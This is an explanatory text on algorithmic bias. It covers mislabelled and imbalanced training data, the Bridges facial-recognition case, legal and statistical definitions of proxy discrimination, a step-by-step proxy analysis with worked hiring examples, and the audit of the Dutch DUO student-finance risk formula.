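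If labels are wrong more often in one group, the model will learn the error, and a test on data with the same faulty labels may not detect it. Measuring devices can also cause such errors. Alderman and colleagues note that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A developer can check by having experts relabel a random sample from each group, using better evidence, and comparing how often the original labels were wrong. A breakdown that includes these error rates is much more useful than one with counts alone.

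### Accurate records of unequal treatment

The labels in the hiring example may be accurate and still record discrimination. The records may correctly show that recruiters hired 200 people from group B, even if recruiters discriminated when choosing whom to hire. Inequality of this kind is the most common explanation for biased algorithms, according to RTAU's *public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a British government blog post. Gebru and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which abandoned an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias.

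Developers sometimes respond by copying records from the smaller group until the groups are the same size. If the hiring tool's developers used each of group B's records four times, they would have 8,000 from each group, with 2,400 labelled "hired" in group A and 800 in group B. The hiring rates would still be 30% and 10%.

The effect on the tool depends on what it reads, which is only whether an applicant has a career gap. Suppose past applicants had gaps as often as current ones, and recruiters hired them as follows:

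| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Everyone, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gap | 2,240 of 6,400 (35%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 32% | 27% |
| With a gap | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 8% | 6% |
| Total | 30% | 10% | 26% | 20% |

The tool can't distinguish the groups, so it learns the combined rates for all applicants. Before copying, it scores applicants without a gap about four times as high as those with one (32% against 8%). After copying, both scores are lower, but the ratio is about the same (27% against 6%). The order of applicants hasn't changed, so the employer's rule selects each group at the same rate as before, and the impact ratio is still 0.70.

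Adjusting the labels wouldn't help this tool either. The developers could give the 200 successful applicants from group B more weight, and those from group A less, until both groups had a hiring rate of 26%. The breakdown would then look even, but the tool would learn hiring rates of 32% for applicants without a career gap and 11% for those with one, and it would rank applicants in the same order as before. Recruiters penalized career gaps in both groups, so balancing the groups wouldn't remove the penalty.

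The breakdown also doesn't show why recruiters hired fewer people from group B, but splitting the records by career gap explains part of the difference. If recruiters had hired members of group B at the same rates as members of group A with the same work history, they would have hired 22.5% of group B (half at 35% and half at 10%). Career gaps therefore account for 7.5 points of the 20-point difference. The other 12.5 points arose among people with the same work history, and could reflect prejudice, differences in other qualifications or both. To investigate, an employer could ask new assessors to judge a sample of the old applications with the names removed.

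If the old decisions were unfair, the developers need a different label, such as performance in a fair test of job skills. Adding more decisions by the same recruiters would only help the model imitate their judgments more precisely.

### When balanced data give unequal results

Training on equal numbers of people from each group is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal results. Weng and colleagues reanalysed the two X-ray collections with their own sampling method and confirmed that the share of women in the training data can affect results, sometimes strongly. But it did not explain all the differences in results between men and women. In one collection, models were better at identifying a collapsed lung in men whatever the training mix, even when trained only on women. The other collection showed the opposite pattern for the same diagnosis.

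Some researchers had suggested that breast tissue makes women's X-rays harder to read. Weng and colleagues cropped the images to remove the breasts, and the differences remained. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. Large differences appeared only in tests on one particular collection, regardless of which had supplied the training data. A biological cause should have had similar effects in both. The cause is more likely something in the collections themselves that a breakdown by sex would not show, perhaps label errors or image quality, though the researchers did not identify it.

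Skewed data can even produce smaller gaps in accuracy than balanced data. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained software to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each training set had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each, and the researchers tried 89 mixes of the dataset's four racial categories. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four categories, which is zero if the software is equally accurate for all of them.

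| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |

The skewed mix was as accurate on average as the balanced one and had less variance. However, the size of the improvement is doubtful, because the balanced model's higher variance may have been due to chance. Of the 22 other mixes closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one, including some with extra Caucasian faces, on which the software was already most accurate.

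Another of their experiments is more convincing because they repeated it five times. They used a leading method to train each model on a single racial group, then tested it on all four. Models trained only on Asian faces were 71.8% accurate on Asian faces, compared with 75.0% for models trained only on African faces and 76.4% for models trained only on Caucasian faces. The photographs of Asian people in the training data were framed differently from those in the test, which may have made them less useful for training, but a demographic breakdown would still count each one equally.

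Researchers have more recently tried to predict when a group's share of the training data will matter. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that already had some training and trained them further on 11 mixes of data, with a group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. With chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the further training included any of them. With skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source.

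Differences in how the model represented the groups internally predicted these results better than the usual explanations did. A model turns each image into a list of numbers. If the lists for men and women with the same disease look alike, what the model learns from men also works for women; otherwise, it needs examples of both. Groups that had been scarce in the original training data, or for which the model had performed badly, did not reliably benefit from a larger share.

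This seems to conflict with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that the share of each sex clearly mattered. The difference may be partly because Larrazabal and colleagues retrained whole models, while Alloula and colleagues mostly adjusted only the last layer. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models, the effect of group shares was up to ten times as large. They warn against using their results as a reason not to invest in data on marginalised groups. The results do show that a developer cannot tell from a table of counts which groups need more data.

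### Models built on data that nobody counted

Many systems now start from a pre-trained model that another company trained on a huge collection of text or images. The developer of a hiring tool may then train it further ("fine-tune" it) on a smaller set of records, such as the employer's 10,000 applications. A breakdown of those applications covers only the fine-tuning data. If the developer only gives a language model written instructions, there are no applications in the training data to count.

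There is also no obvious way to count the people in the original collection. Unlike a table of job applicants, web text doesn't have one row per person and a label for each. A group may appear in it as authors, as subjects of news stories or as targets of insults. A large number of mentions could make the model better informed about a group or more prejudiced against it.

Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two radiology models, each pre-trained on over a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, while balancing it by the type of X-ray, such as the direction from which it was taken, raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. For these models, a breakdown by X-ray type would have been more useful than a demographic one. The split between men and women in the fine-tuning data would have been weak evidence of whether the models were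 fair or biased.

Testers can examine the finished model instead of its training data. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested a pre-trained model using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. They checked whether the model's internal numbers differed by sex and race, and compared how well it detected disease in each group. They needed to know the sex and race of each patient in the test, but not of everyone in the original training data. Paired tests can similarly be used to check language models without a demographic breakdown of their training data.

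### Bridges and the undisclosed training data

A developer may also know what is in its training data and refuse to disclose it, as happened in a British case about live facial recognition. South Wales Police used cameras to scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged this in court, arguing in part that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, think the case raises a general question about whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm for discrimination.

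The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) describes expert evidence from Anil Jain, a computer scientist. He said that an imbalance in the training data could cause facial recognition software to make more errors for some groups. To find out whether the software was biased, he said, the police would at least need figures such as the numbers of men and women and of people of different races in the data. A witness for the manufacturer, NEC, replied that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive. He said only that it had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain considered this insufficient.

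The police also offered results from their own use of the software. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no sign of bias. The alerts were false for 124 of 188 men (66%) and 84 of 102 women (82%), though two watchlist faces with very common features had caused many of the false alerts for women. Almost everyone who triggered an alert was white.

The court pointed out that the officer did not know how many people of each sex and race had walked past the cameras, because the system deleted the data of nearly everyone who did not trigger an alert. Those numbers could change the conclusion. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women had passed, the false positive rate would have been 0.25% for men and 0.17% for women. If 80,000 men and 20,000 women had passed, it would have been 0.16% for men and 0.42% for women.

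The lower court had rejected Bridges's argument, partly because nobody had shown that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said that this "put the cart before the horse", because British public authorities must by law give due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, which includes taking reasonable steps to find out what they do not yet know. The police could not pass this duty on to a supplier, even if NEC's wish for secrecy was understandable. Having officers check each match was not enough either, since people also misidentify faces. The duty applied equally during and after a trial of the technology.

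The court declared that the police had failed to comply with the duty because they had not done everything they reasonably could. It criticised them for never having checked for bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". That leaves a public body free to commission a test instead of obtaining a demographic breakdown, which the court did not insist on. The court also did not find that the software was biased, order NEC to disclose its data or decide which expert was right.

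Testing the software would probably have been more informative than a breakdown of its training data. Jain treated the training data's make-up as the minimum needed to detect bias, but the X-ray and face recognition experiments show that balanced data can produce unequal errors. Even with full disclosure from NEC, the police would still have needed to know how often the software was wrong about each group. The National Physical Laboratory later measured this for Cognitec's software without a count of the faces in the training data.

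## What makes one variable a proxy for another

A proxy variable is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it in a decision. A bank that rejects applicants from certain postcodes in a segregated city can turn away much the same people as one that rejects them by race. Most people object to this, but for different reasons, which lead to different definitions. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares these definitions.

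### Rival definitions

The simplest definition of a proxy is any feature that is statistically associated with the protected characteristic. This is too broad, because most features are at least slightly associated with it. The association also varies from place to place. Tschantz imagines a feature that is uncorrelated with the characteristic worldwide, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. A supplier could test a hiring tool that uses this feature on worldwide data and truthfully report no proxy, even though the feature would be a proxy for an employer in Atlanta.

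Even a strong association between two variables may not make one a proxy for the other. The gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is associated with race, but a doctor who tests for it to predict the disease is not using it as a proxy for race.

Niki Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy causally, as a feature that the protected characteristic may have affected. This excludes coincidental correlations, but also some features that many people would call proxies. For example, an employer could avoid workers with high medical costs by hiring only people willing to collect shopping trolleys. Low medical costs don't cause that willingness, since both come from good health.

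Other definitions concern how the feature is used in the decision. One requires that the feature influence the result, so that changing it would change the outcome for some people. Another requires that somebody chose the feature in order to target the group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes an employer who uses postcodes to hide that they refuse to hire people of a certain ethnicity, but adds that accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common. Requiring intent would therefore miss many cases in machine learning, where an algorithm selects whatever features predict the label and nobody may know what else those features reveal.

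Tschantz considers the case for calling something proxy discrimination stronger when more of these relationships hold, and when they hold more strongly, but does not choose one of them as the test. That view is reasonable, but it does not give auditors the rule they need.

### Association and influence together

Datta and colleagues' rule is that a system uses a proxy if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the protected characteristic and also influences the result. They illustrate this with a bank that lends in four areas, two mostly white and two mostly Black. Suppose the areas have equal numbers of applicants, half of whom are keen to borrow.

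| Who gets a loan | Approved in white areas | Approved in Black areas | Does the bank use a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the white areas | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Everyone in one white area and one Black area | 50% | 50% | No |
| Keen applicants in the white areas, and reluctant ones in the Black areas | 50% | 50% | Yes |

To be a proxy, a variable must be associated with a group and influence the decision. Postcodes that a bank holds but its model ignores fail the influence condition, and features that affect the decision but are unrelated to any group fail the association condition.

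The middle rule shows why the step in the calculation must itself be associated with race. Postcodes here indicate race and decide who gets a loan, but this rule does not divide them by race. The last rule does separate white areas from Black ones, but masks the effect by approving Black applicants who are unlikely to take the loan. Its impact ratio is 1.00, so a tester has to look inside the model to find the separation and cannot rely on comparing selection rates.

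Datta and colleagues also require the association to work in both directions. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the changing room is a proxy for sex because each can be inferred from the other. A locker number also reveals its user's sex, but it is not a proxy because it cannot be inferred from sex. This requirement keeps the definition from covering every detailed piece of data that contains a clue about group membership.

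### How weak features combine

Many features that each weakly predict a person's group can together predict it accurately. Suppose half of an employer's applicants are women, and its files list 25 interests, each shared by 60% of women and 40% of men. Guessing an applicant's sex from any one interest is right 60% of the time. If the interests are otherwise unrelated, guessing "woman" for everyone with at least 13 of them is right 85% of the time. Deleting one interest lowers this only to 84%, while having 101 such interests would raise it to 98%. Real features overlap, so a model would need more of them for the same accuracy, but it may have thousands.

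Variables can identify a protected characteristic in combination even when none of them does so alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being above a certain age is enough to show that an applicant is a man, but every applicant who meets both conditions is one.

Deleting the protected column often fails because other variables still carry the same information. Barocas and Selbst call this remaining information "redundant encodings", according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

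In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about a characteristic remains in a dataset after the characteristic is deleted. They trained models to predict it from the other features. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.93 for sex in US census data, 0.98 for race in data on crime rates and 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data.

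To imitate prejudiced records, the researchers then changed a fifth of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable and trained new models without the protected column. In the census data, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 8 percentage points to 21. In the COMPAS data, which has weaker proxies, the racial gap rose from 17 points to 21, an increase that could be due to chance. When the researchers removed the most revealing features one at a time, the false labels did less harm. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) similarly reports that, in hiring, deleting the protected variable helps if the remaining features are only weakly related to it but changes little otherwise.

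Clues to an applicant's gender are hard to remove from written applications because they are in the wording. Amazon's abandoned hiring system marked down résumés containing terms associated with women, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026). *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers had anonymised them and made the language gender-neutral. German offers extra clues because its grammar marks gender.

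Part of a single feature can also act as a proxy. Weerts and colleagues examined a "relationship" column in the census data. "Husband" applied to 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" to 2,328 women and three men, but "not in family" applied to many of both. The column's overall association with sex was therefore only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. To account for such cases, Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, judges a feature by its most revealing part. In one simulation, a group made up about 20% of all records but 91% of those in one tenth of a feature's range. The ordinary correlation between the feature and the group was 0.02, too low to suggest a proxy.

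### Standing in for a group or for an outcome

"Proxy" can also mean a substitute for something hard to measure. In *Griggs*, the high-school diploma was supposed to stand in for the ability to do a job, much as the cost of care stood in for health needs in the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied. Substitutes like these cause trouble when they are inaccurate, unlike a proxy for a group, which causes trouble when it tracks the group accurately. A career gap can be both kinds of proxy, because it may indicate outdated skills and is also more common in group B.

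The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz use this distinction to limit proxy discrimination to cases where a feature is useful because of its link to the protected characteristic. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives an invented example in which a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both features lose all their predictive power, so they had predicted defaults only through their link to divorce.

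The career gap, by contrast, is mostly not a proxy for group under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. In the training data, the hiring rates of applicants with and without a gap differed by 24 percentage points overall, by 25 within group A and by 10 within group B. The average difference within groups, weighted by group size, is 22 points, so group membership explains only about two of the 24 points.

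However, this shows only that career gaps predict the recruiters' decisions. If recruiters had rejected people with gaps because they associated gaps with group B, the numbers could look the same. The method can also mislead when two features predict equally well. Tschantz points out that some algorithms split the weight evenly between them, so either can appear to be a proxy for the other.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

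| Feature and characteristic | Does the feature reveal the group? | Could it predict the outcome within one group? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and sex | Almost perfectly if someone is pregnant, barely otherwise | Yes, for time away from work |
| Pensionable age and sex, when it was 60 for women and 65 for men | Perfectly from 60 to 64, not at other ages | Perhaps, for income |
| Postcode and race | It depends on the city | Yes for flood damage, less clearly for repaying a loan |
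| Lifting strength and sex | Partly | Yes in a warehouse, probably not in an office |
| Career gap and group | Partly | Yes, for recruiters' past decisions |

Pregnancy scores low under a definition that requires association in both directions, because most women are not pregnant at any given time. If half of applicants are women and one woman in 25 is pregnant, pregnancy scores about 0.02 on Datta and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1. The career gap scores about 0.04, although it is a much less certain sign of a person's sex. Prince and Schwarcz's definition may also miss pregnancy, because pregnancy predicts time away from work even among women. Yet under *Dekker*, a decision based on pregnancy is direct sex discrimination.

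Whether a feature is a proxy can depend on what it is used for. A warehouse could test whether applicants can lift the boxes it handles, and two people with the same result would be equally able to do the work, whatever their sex. If an office used the same test, the results would indicate something about applicants' sex but little about their ability to do the work. Sharma objects to definitions that depend on the outcome because they make a feature a proxy in one task but not in another, but lifting strength does seem to be a proxy for sex in the office and not in the warehouse.

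### When a proxy becomes direct discrimination

The pensionable age example comes from *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a council that gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age. Mr James had to pay, while his wife, who was the same age, got in free. The Court of Appeal found no direct discrimination, because the council applied the same condition to both sexes and had not acted because of his sex. The House of Lords disagreed in 1990. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* explains that motive was irrelevant and that the question was whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

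British courts now look for an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected characteristic. According to Weerts and colleagues, this means everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, but not everyone with the characteristic has to be disadvantaged. Pensionable age met this test because, among people of the same age, only men were disadvantaged.

The EU's Court of Justice applies a somewhat broader test, asking whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be. Wearing such signs does not correspond exactly to religion, since some people wear them for political reasons, but some religions require a head covering.

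The boundary is less clear for ethnic origin. In *Jyske Finans*, the court refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. The CJEU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) describes a later case about a Danish housing law that applies to areas where over half of residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The court's Advocate General, who advises it independently, considered this direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. The judges did not fully adopt that opinion, according to EU Law Analysis (2026).

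Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithms directly discriminate even when the protected characteristic is not an input. A claimant would have to show that the model used a criterion inextricably linked to that characteristic, and that the criterion significantly influenced a worse result for the claimant, though it would not have to be the main cause. As with other direct discrimination, the criterion's usefulness for prediction would generally be no defence. In *Test-Achats*, the Court of Justice barred insurers from basing premiums on sex, even though sex helps to predict claims.

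The argument is strong for single features such as "husband", but less certain for combinations that an algorithm has found. Courts have not settled whether those count, and chance alone can make a combination look perfectly linked to a group. Suppose a model sorts the invented tool's 1,000 applicants into 200 combinations of features, with five people in each. Even if the combinations were unrelated to group, about 16 would contain only members of group A and about two would contain only members of group B. A claimant would therefore also need to explain why the link exists, which is easy for the old boys' school.

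American law gives less weight to a near-perfect match. In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, 98 to 99% of whom were men, because it found no intention to discriminate.

### Whether predictive power excuses a proxy

Most disputes concern features that help predict both a person's group and the outcome. Fagan notes that American lenders routinely use income, debt and credit scores because these help predict repayment, though all three correlate with race. A lender has to replace them only if there is a less discriminatory alternative. The best argument for this approach is that banning every correlated feature would leave little to base decisions on. Applicants from a disadvantaged group would also lose the chance to show a good record.

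James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich argue that an employer should not do indirectly what it is not allowed to do directly. If an employer cannot explain why its model is not merely using some features as a proxy for race, they say, a court should assume that the model is doing so. Prince and Schwarcz add that an accurate proxy can produce exactly the outcomes that the law was meant to prevent. If a lender is not allowed to charge divorced people more, it makes little sense to let it charge more to people who have changed their surname, when a changed surname predicts default only because it signals divorce.

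That objection is convincing when a feature loses its predictive power once group membership is known, but much weaker for a feature like lifting strength in warehouse work. Many features fall between the two. Fagan would remove a proxy whenever the model is just as accurate without it, and suggests that lawmakers could cap the strength of proxies whose removal would slightly reduce accuracy.

A developer can sometimes alter a feature instead of deleting it. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, gives the example of credit history, whose length can reveal a borrower's age. Recording every history longer than 15 years as "15 or more" would hide which borrowers are oldest while still distinguishing new borrowers from established ones. Sharma also developed software that makes subtler adjustments, and tested it on education as a predictor of income. At three of the settings tested, the altered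 feature kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. But the adjustment only limits what one feature reveals by itself, and the remaining features together may still reveal a person's group.

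## How a proxy analysis is carried out

A proxy analysis looks for features that stand in for a protected characteristic and measures how much of a disparity they account for. The analyst needs each applicant's features, group and result, and preferably a way to run the system on altered applications. The work has five steps:

1. Predict each person's group from the features.
2. Measure how much each feature influences the output.
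3. Compare the groups' selection rates among people with the same value of the feature.
4. Check whether the feature predicts the real outcome, and does so equally well in each group.
5. Remove, replace or coarsen the feature, retrain the model, and measure disparity and accuracy again.

### Whether the features reveal the group

The invented hiring tool uses only career gaps, so the best guess of a person's group is "group B" for everyone with a gap and "group A" for everyone else. This guess is wrong for 20% of group A and 50% of group B. The average of the two, 35%, is the balanced error. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because guessing "group A" for everyone is right 60% of the time and uses no information. The balanced error of that guess is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. If a tool has many features, the analyst trains a model to predict group from them and measures its balanced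 error on people the model was not trained on.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, connect this error to the four-fifths rule:

1. Suppose a decision rule selects a share β of group B and its impact ratio is 0.8 or lower. Group A's selection rate must then be at least 1.25β.
2. Use the decisions to guess group: "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected. The guess is wrong for the selected members of group B, a share β, and for the rejected members of group A, a share of at most 1 − 1.25β.
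3. The balanced error is therefore at most (β + 1 − 1.25β)/2, which equals 1/2 − β/8.

If nobody can predict group from the features with an error this low, no rule that uses only those features and selects a share β of group B can have such a ratio. For the hiring tool, β is 0.35 and the limit on the error is 45.6%. The balanced error is 35%, which is below the limit, so the test doesn't rule out a violation. It doesn't establish one either, because another rule could use the same feature harmlessly.

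The test is of little use for very selective employers. If an employer selects 2% of group B, the limit on balanced error is 49.75%, and almost any feature predicts group with a lower error. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a rule can produce a severe disparity and still be almost useless for guessing group. For example, a rule that selects 1% of group A and 0.5% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.50 and a balanced error of 49.75%. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from the protected group and not hiring them.

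A high error may also mean only that the analyst's model was too weak to find the information. A result that shows no problem applies only to the four-fifths rule, while courts look more favourably on tests of statistical significance, according to Watkins and Chen.

### Influence, and comparing like with like

Datta and colleagues carry out the second step by replacing a feature's value with the value from a randomly chosen person, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the decision changes. In the hiring tool, 68% of applicants have no gap and 32% have one, so a swap changes an applicant's answer 43.5% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Each changed answer moves the chance of advancing by 50 percentage points, so about 22% of swaps change the decision.

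In the third step, the advancement rate is the same in both groups for people without a career gap (60%) and for people with one (10%), so career gaps account for the whole 15-point disparity.

Real results are rarely this simple. Suppose only 50% of group B's applicants without a gap had advanced, making group B's selection rate 30% and the disparity 20 points. If the analyst uses group A's 50-point penalty for a gap, gaps account for 15 of the 20 points. If the analyst uses group B's 40-point penalty, they account for 12. Both calculations are legitimate, so the analyst should state which one was used.

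Comparing similar applicants can also hide harm. If recruiters had given group B unfairly low ratings for "culture fit", and the tool selected people by those ratings, applicants with equal ratings would advance at equal rates in both groups. The comparison would show no disparity, even though prejudice had caused one.

### Predictive value and possible replacements

The fourth step needs a measure of the real outcome, not the recruiters' past decisions. The example had 360 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose their work histories were as follows:

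| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, of those without a gap | 300 of 480 (62.5%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Qualified, of those with a gap | 60 of 120 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

A gap lowers the chance of being qualified by 12.5 percentage points in group A and 10 in group B. The 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so there is no sign that gaps predict qualification better in one group than in the other. If gaps had not predicted qualification in group B, the tool would have been penalising half of that group for something irrelevant.

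For the fifth step, suppose every version of the tool advances 440 people and chooses at random among applicants it scores equally. One version counts only career gaps of more than three years, which 30 people in group A and 40 in group B have. Of these 70 people, 30% are qualified and 10% advance. Another version replaces career gaps with a short skills test and advances only people who pass. In both groups, 80% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people pass the test.

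| Version | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Share of those advanced who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps over one year | 50% | 35% | 0.70 | 59% |
| No use of gaps | 44% | 44% | 1.00 | 56% |
| Gaps over three years | 45% | 43% | 0.96 | 58% |
| Skills test | 46% | 42% | 0.92 | 77% |

The original version advances about 15 more qualified people than choosing by lot, out of 440. Coarsening the feature keeps nearly half of that gain and removes most of the disparity. The skills test advances more qualified people than the original version and produces less disparity, so an employer who could afford it would struggle to defend using the career gap. The choice is harder if no such test exists, because somebody has to decide whether advancing 15 more qualified people justifies a 15-point disparity.

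A tool with many features needs more than one round of analysis. After the developer removes a feature and retrains, the model may put more weight on other features that carry the same information, so the analyst has to repeat it from the first step.

### Proxies made of several features

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, search for combinations of features that act as a proxy together. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Any part of that sum is a "component", which may include each weighted feature fully, partly or not at all. The researchers measure two things about a component:

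- **Association** is its squared correlation with the protected characteristic, from 0 to 1.
- **Influence** is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output.

A component is a proxy if its association and influence both exceed thresholds that the analyst chooses. The researchers advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05. The career gap has an association of about 0.10 and an influence of 1, because it is the tool's only feature, so it would count as a proxy.

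There are infinitely many components, so software looks for the most influential one whose association exceeds the threshold. If even that component has too little influence, the model contains no proxy. The exact search sometimes fails, so Yeom and colleagues also offer a faster version that overestimates influence, so that it never misses a proxy but can report one where none exists.

Researchers tried the method on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 features. The single feature most closely tied to a community's racial make-up had an association of 0.73, while a combination of 58 features reached 0.85. In an imitation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, they found only weak proxies for race, which came largely from gang membership. The analyst can tell the software to exempt such a feature as justified,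 but the software does not check whether it is.

Exempting any one feature made little difference to the crime model, because related features formed proxies nearly as strong. This overlap also makes it hard to tell how much each feature contributes. Suppose a hiring tool penalised career gaps by 25 points and the lack of a recent reference by another 25, and exactly the same people had both. Deleting either feature and retraining would change nothing, because the model would shift its weight to the other. An analyst who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both would show that together they caused the disparity, but no test could show how much each contributed.

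### What causal paths add

Causal path analysis tries to explain why a feature and a group go together, which association alone can't do. It begins with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the hiring tool, one arrow might run from group to career gaps, perhaps because members of group B do more unpaid care work, and another from career gaps to selection. The analyst estimates the effect along each path and then judges which paths are acceptable. Here the path through career gaps accounts for all 15 points, and a direct path from group to selection accounts for none.

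The arithmetic is the same as before, but the causal claim depends on the diagram being right. Suppose the extra gaps arose because a factory closed in a district where many members of group B happen to live. The hiring records would be identical, but group membership would not be a cause of career gaps. A definition that counts only effects of the protected characteristic, such as that of Kilbertus and colleagues, would treat the gap as a proxy in the first case but not in the second. Yeom and colleagues treat any association as suspect, so they need no diagram, but they can't distinguish the two cases.

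An analyst who draws a diagram needs knowledge from outside the data and has to assume that no unrecorded cause affects two of the variables. The diagram can help the analyst avoid a misleading comparison. In an example from Fagan, discrimination lowers African Americans' socioeconomic status on average, so comparing only people of equal status would hide the effects of discrimination.

### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

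In the fifth step, the analyst can use software to search for alternatives instead of only trying a few changes by hand, because many models may predict about equally well while selecting different people. Talia Gillis and colleagues developed such a search for linear lending models. The analyst sets the performance the lender needs, and the software looks for the model with the smallest disparity at that level. It either returns a model with less disparity than the lender's or proves that none exists. That proof is strong evidence for a lender, but it covers only linear models with the same features and data. The search would not have found the skills test, which required new information.

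Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas studied the limits of searching for less discriminatory alternatives. A model that looks better on the data used to find it may not be better for new applicants. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on 1,000 applicants, every model has a true impact ratio of 0.70, and their chance errors are independent. The highest measured ratio would typically be about 0.85. A developer should therefore test the chosen model again on people whose data wasn't used in the search. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a definition of a less discriminatory alternative can't be purely numerical and has to include a standard of reasonableness. They also show that finding the best alternative can be computationally hard, but they don't regard this as a reason to stop searching.

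It is also unclear how long a company must keep looking. Fagan doubts that companies can be trusted to do a costly search against their own interests, and would leave the search to the people suing them, provided those people can get data for testing.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a simple formula to help decide whose address to check. The formula gave students up to 180 points, with higher scores for vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. Staff worked through lists in order of score and chose whom to visit. More than 350,000 students received a score, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

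In 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by lawyers in these cases had a migration background. That was a reason to investigate, but students with lawyers may differ from the rest. DUO did not record migration background, so Algorithm Audit, the foundation it hired to test the system, could not measure the disparity in its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied totals for about 1,400 groups of students, without identifying anyone. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these totals to analyse the three features.

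In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 students with this grant had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe.

| Feature | Who got more points | Share with a non-European background, 2014 | Link with misuse in random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of education | Vocational students | 63% in the lowest vocational courses, 13% at universities | In 2014 but not in 2017 |
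| Distance from parents | Those living nearby | Over 42% within 1 km, 11% beyond 50 km | At some distances |
| Age | Younger students | 43% of those aged 25 to 50, far fewer of the youngest | Not established |

Education and distance were strong proxies that raised the scores of students with a non-European background. Age lowered their scores, but not enough to offset this, and they were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classed as high-risk. Once education was known, distance added little information about background. Among students on the lowest vocational courses, 57.5% of those living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 53.5% of those living far away.

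The same comparison for 2019 gives a ratio of 0.9, but this doesn't show that the formula was unbiased. The ratio is low largely because the formula couldn't score students whose parents' address was unknown, and about 70% of those students had a non-European background. Among students with a score, the published totals imply that about 48% of those with a non-European background were classed as high-risk, compared with 34% of everyone else.

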